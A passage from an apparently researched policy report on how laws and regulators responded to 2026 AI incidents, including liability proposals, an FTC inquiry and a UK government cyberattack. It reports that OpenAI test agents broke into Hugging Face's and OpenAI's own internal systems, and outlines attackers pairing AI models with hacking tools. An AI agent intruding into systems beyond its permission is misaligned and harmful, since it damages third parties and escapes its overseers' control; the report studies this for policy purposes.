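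It is less clear what prosecutors can do with such a report. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, was written for human intruders, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. LawAI thinks prosecutors have a reasonable argument, but courts would have to settle difficult questions about intent and corporate responsibility. LawAI wants prosecutors to try that argument, and it wants Congress to amend the law to clearly cover developers who recklessly let their agents break into other people's systems.

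A New Jersey bill, A5090, would go further by letting the state's attorney general seek penalties and damages whenever a developer's AI system engages in criminal conduct. This would encourage companies to contain their agents without prescribing how. But liability applies only after harm has occurred, and only if investigators can trace an attack to its source.

California held a legislative hearing within three weeks of OpenAI's announcement, and Snow's evidence made the gap in the law hard to deny. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, has opened an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported that an official confirmed the inquiry on 30 September. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed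 the Hugging Face incident. The inquiry shows that a general regulator can investigate AI companies without a new AI law.

Emergency powers written for AI would have helped little while the attack was under way. On 16 July, a minister with the power to shut down AI systems would have known that an AI agent had attacked Hugging Face, but not which company to order to stop it. OpenAI's agents kept breaking into OpenAI's own internal systems until 19 July.

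The companies contained the incident themselves. Hugging Face stopped the activity on its systems, and OpenAI halted the tests and deactivated the internal model. OpenAI (2026) mentions no government order in its July announcement of the incident. A legal power to order a shutdown would have mattered if OpenAI had refused to act, but none of these incidents involved such a refusal.

### How far these cases can be trusted

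The public knows about these few incidents because a company disclosed them or an outsider noticed them. LawAI cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of cases in which frontier models did things evaluators would consider problematic. The published incidents may be the worst of these or just the easiest to find. OpenAI appears most often, possibly because it contains its agents badly, discloses more than its competitors, or draws more scrutiny from researchers.

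None of the incidents caused mass casualties, so they provide no evidence about whether hospitals, power companies or emergency ministers could cope with a catastrophe caused by AI. An agency that investigates a data breach competently over several weeks might still be overwhelmed if hospitals started failing within hours.

The laws were also very new. SB 53 had been in force for about six months when the agents attacked Hugging Face. The EU's duties on model providers had applied for almost a year, but the Commission could not yet enforce them. Nobody can tell from this period whether the threat of a fine makes companies report more. But one incident is enough to show that a definition leaves something out, so lawyers didn't need many cases to find gaps in the Californian and European texts.

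### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

The November attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions was different because the government was the victim, so it didn't need a developer to tell it that something was wrong. Staff detected the attack on the night of Thursday 26 November, and by Saturday the department had confirmed that it was deliberate, according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026). The National Cyber Security Centre and another government cyber team joined the investigation.

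Burnham suspected that the attackers had used AI tools, but investigators have not publicly established this. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the government has not named any tool, method or culprit. Burnham spoke only four days after staff detected the attack. Ordinary automated software can also carry out fast, persistent attacks.

His suspicion is plausible, given the recent rise in AI-assisted attacks. The attackers connected AI models to conventional hacking tools, and the models planned steps and adapted to the results. The National Cyber Security Centre found that the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses and that AI gave them no abilities ordinary criminals lacked, but let them work faster, more persistently and more cheaply. Ordinary cybersecurity, such as repairing known faults, would therefore stop many such attacks, with or without AI.

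If the attackers did use AI, a developer's records could help identify them only if the model was closed. The developer of an open model running on the attackers' own computers would have nothing to report.
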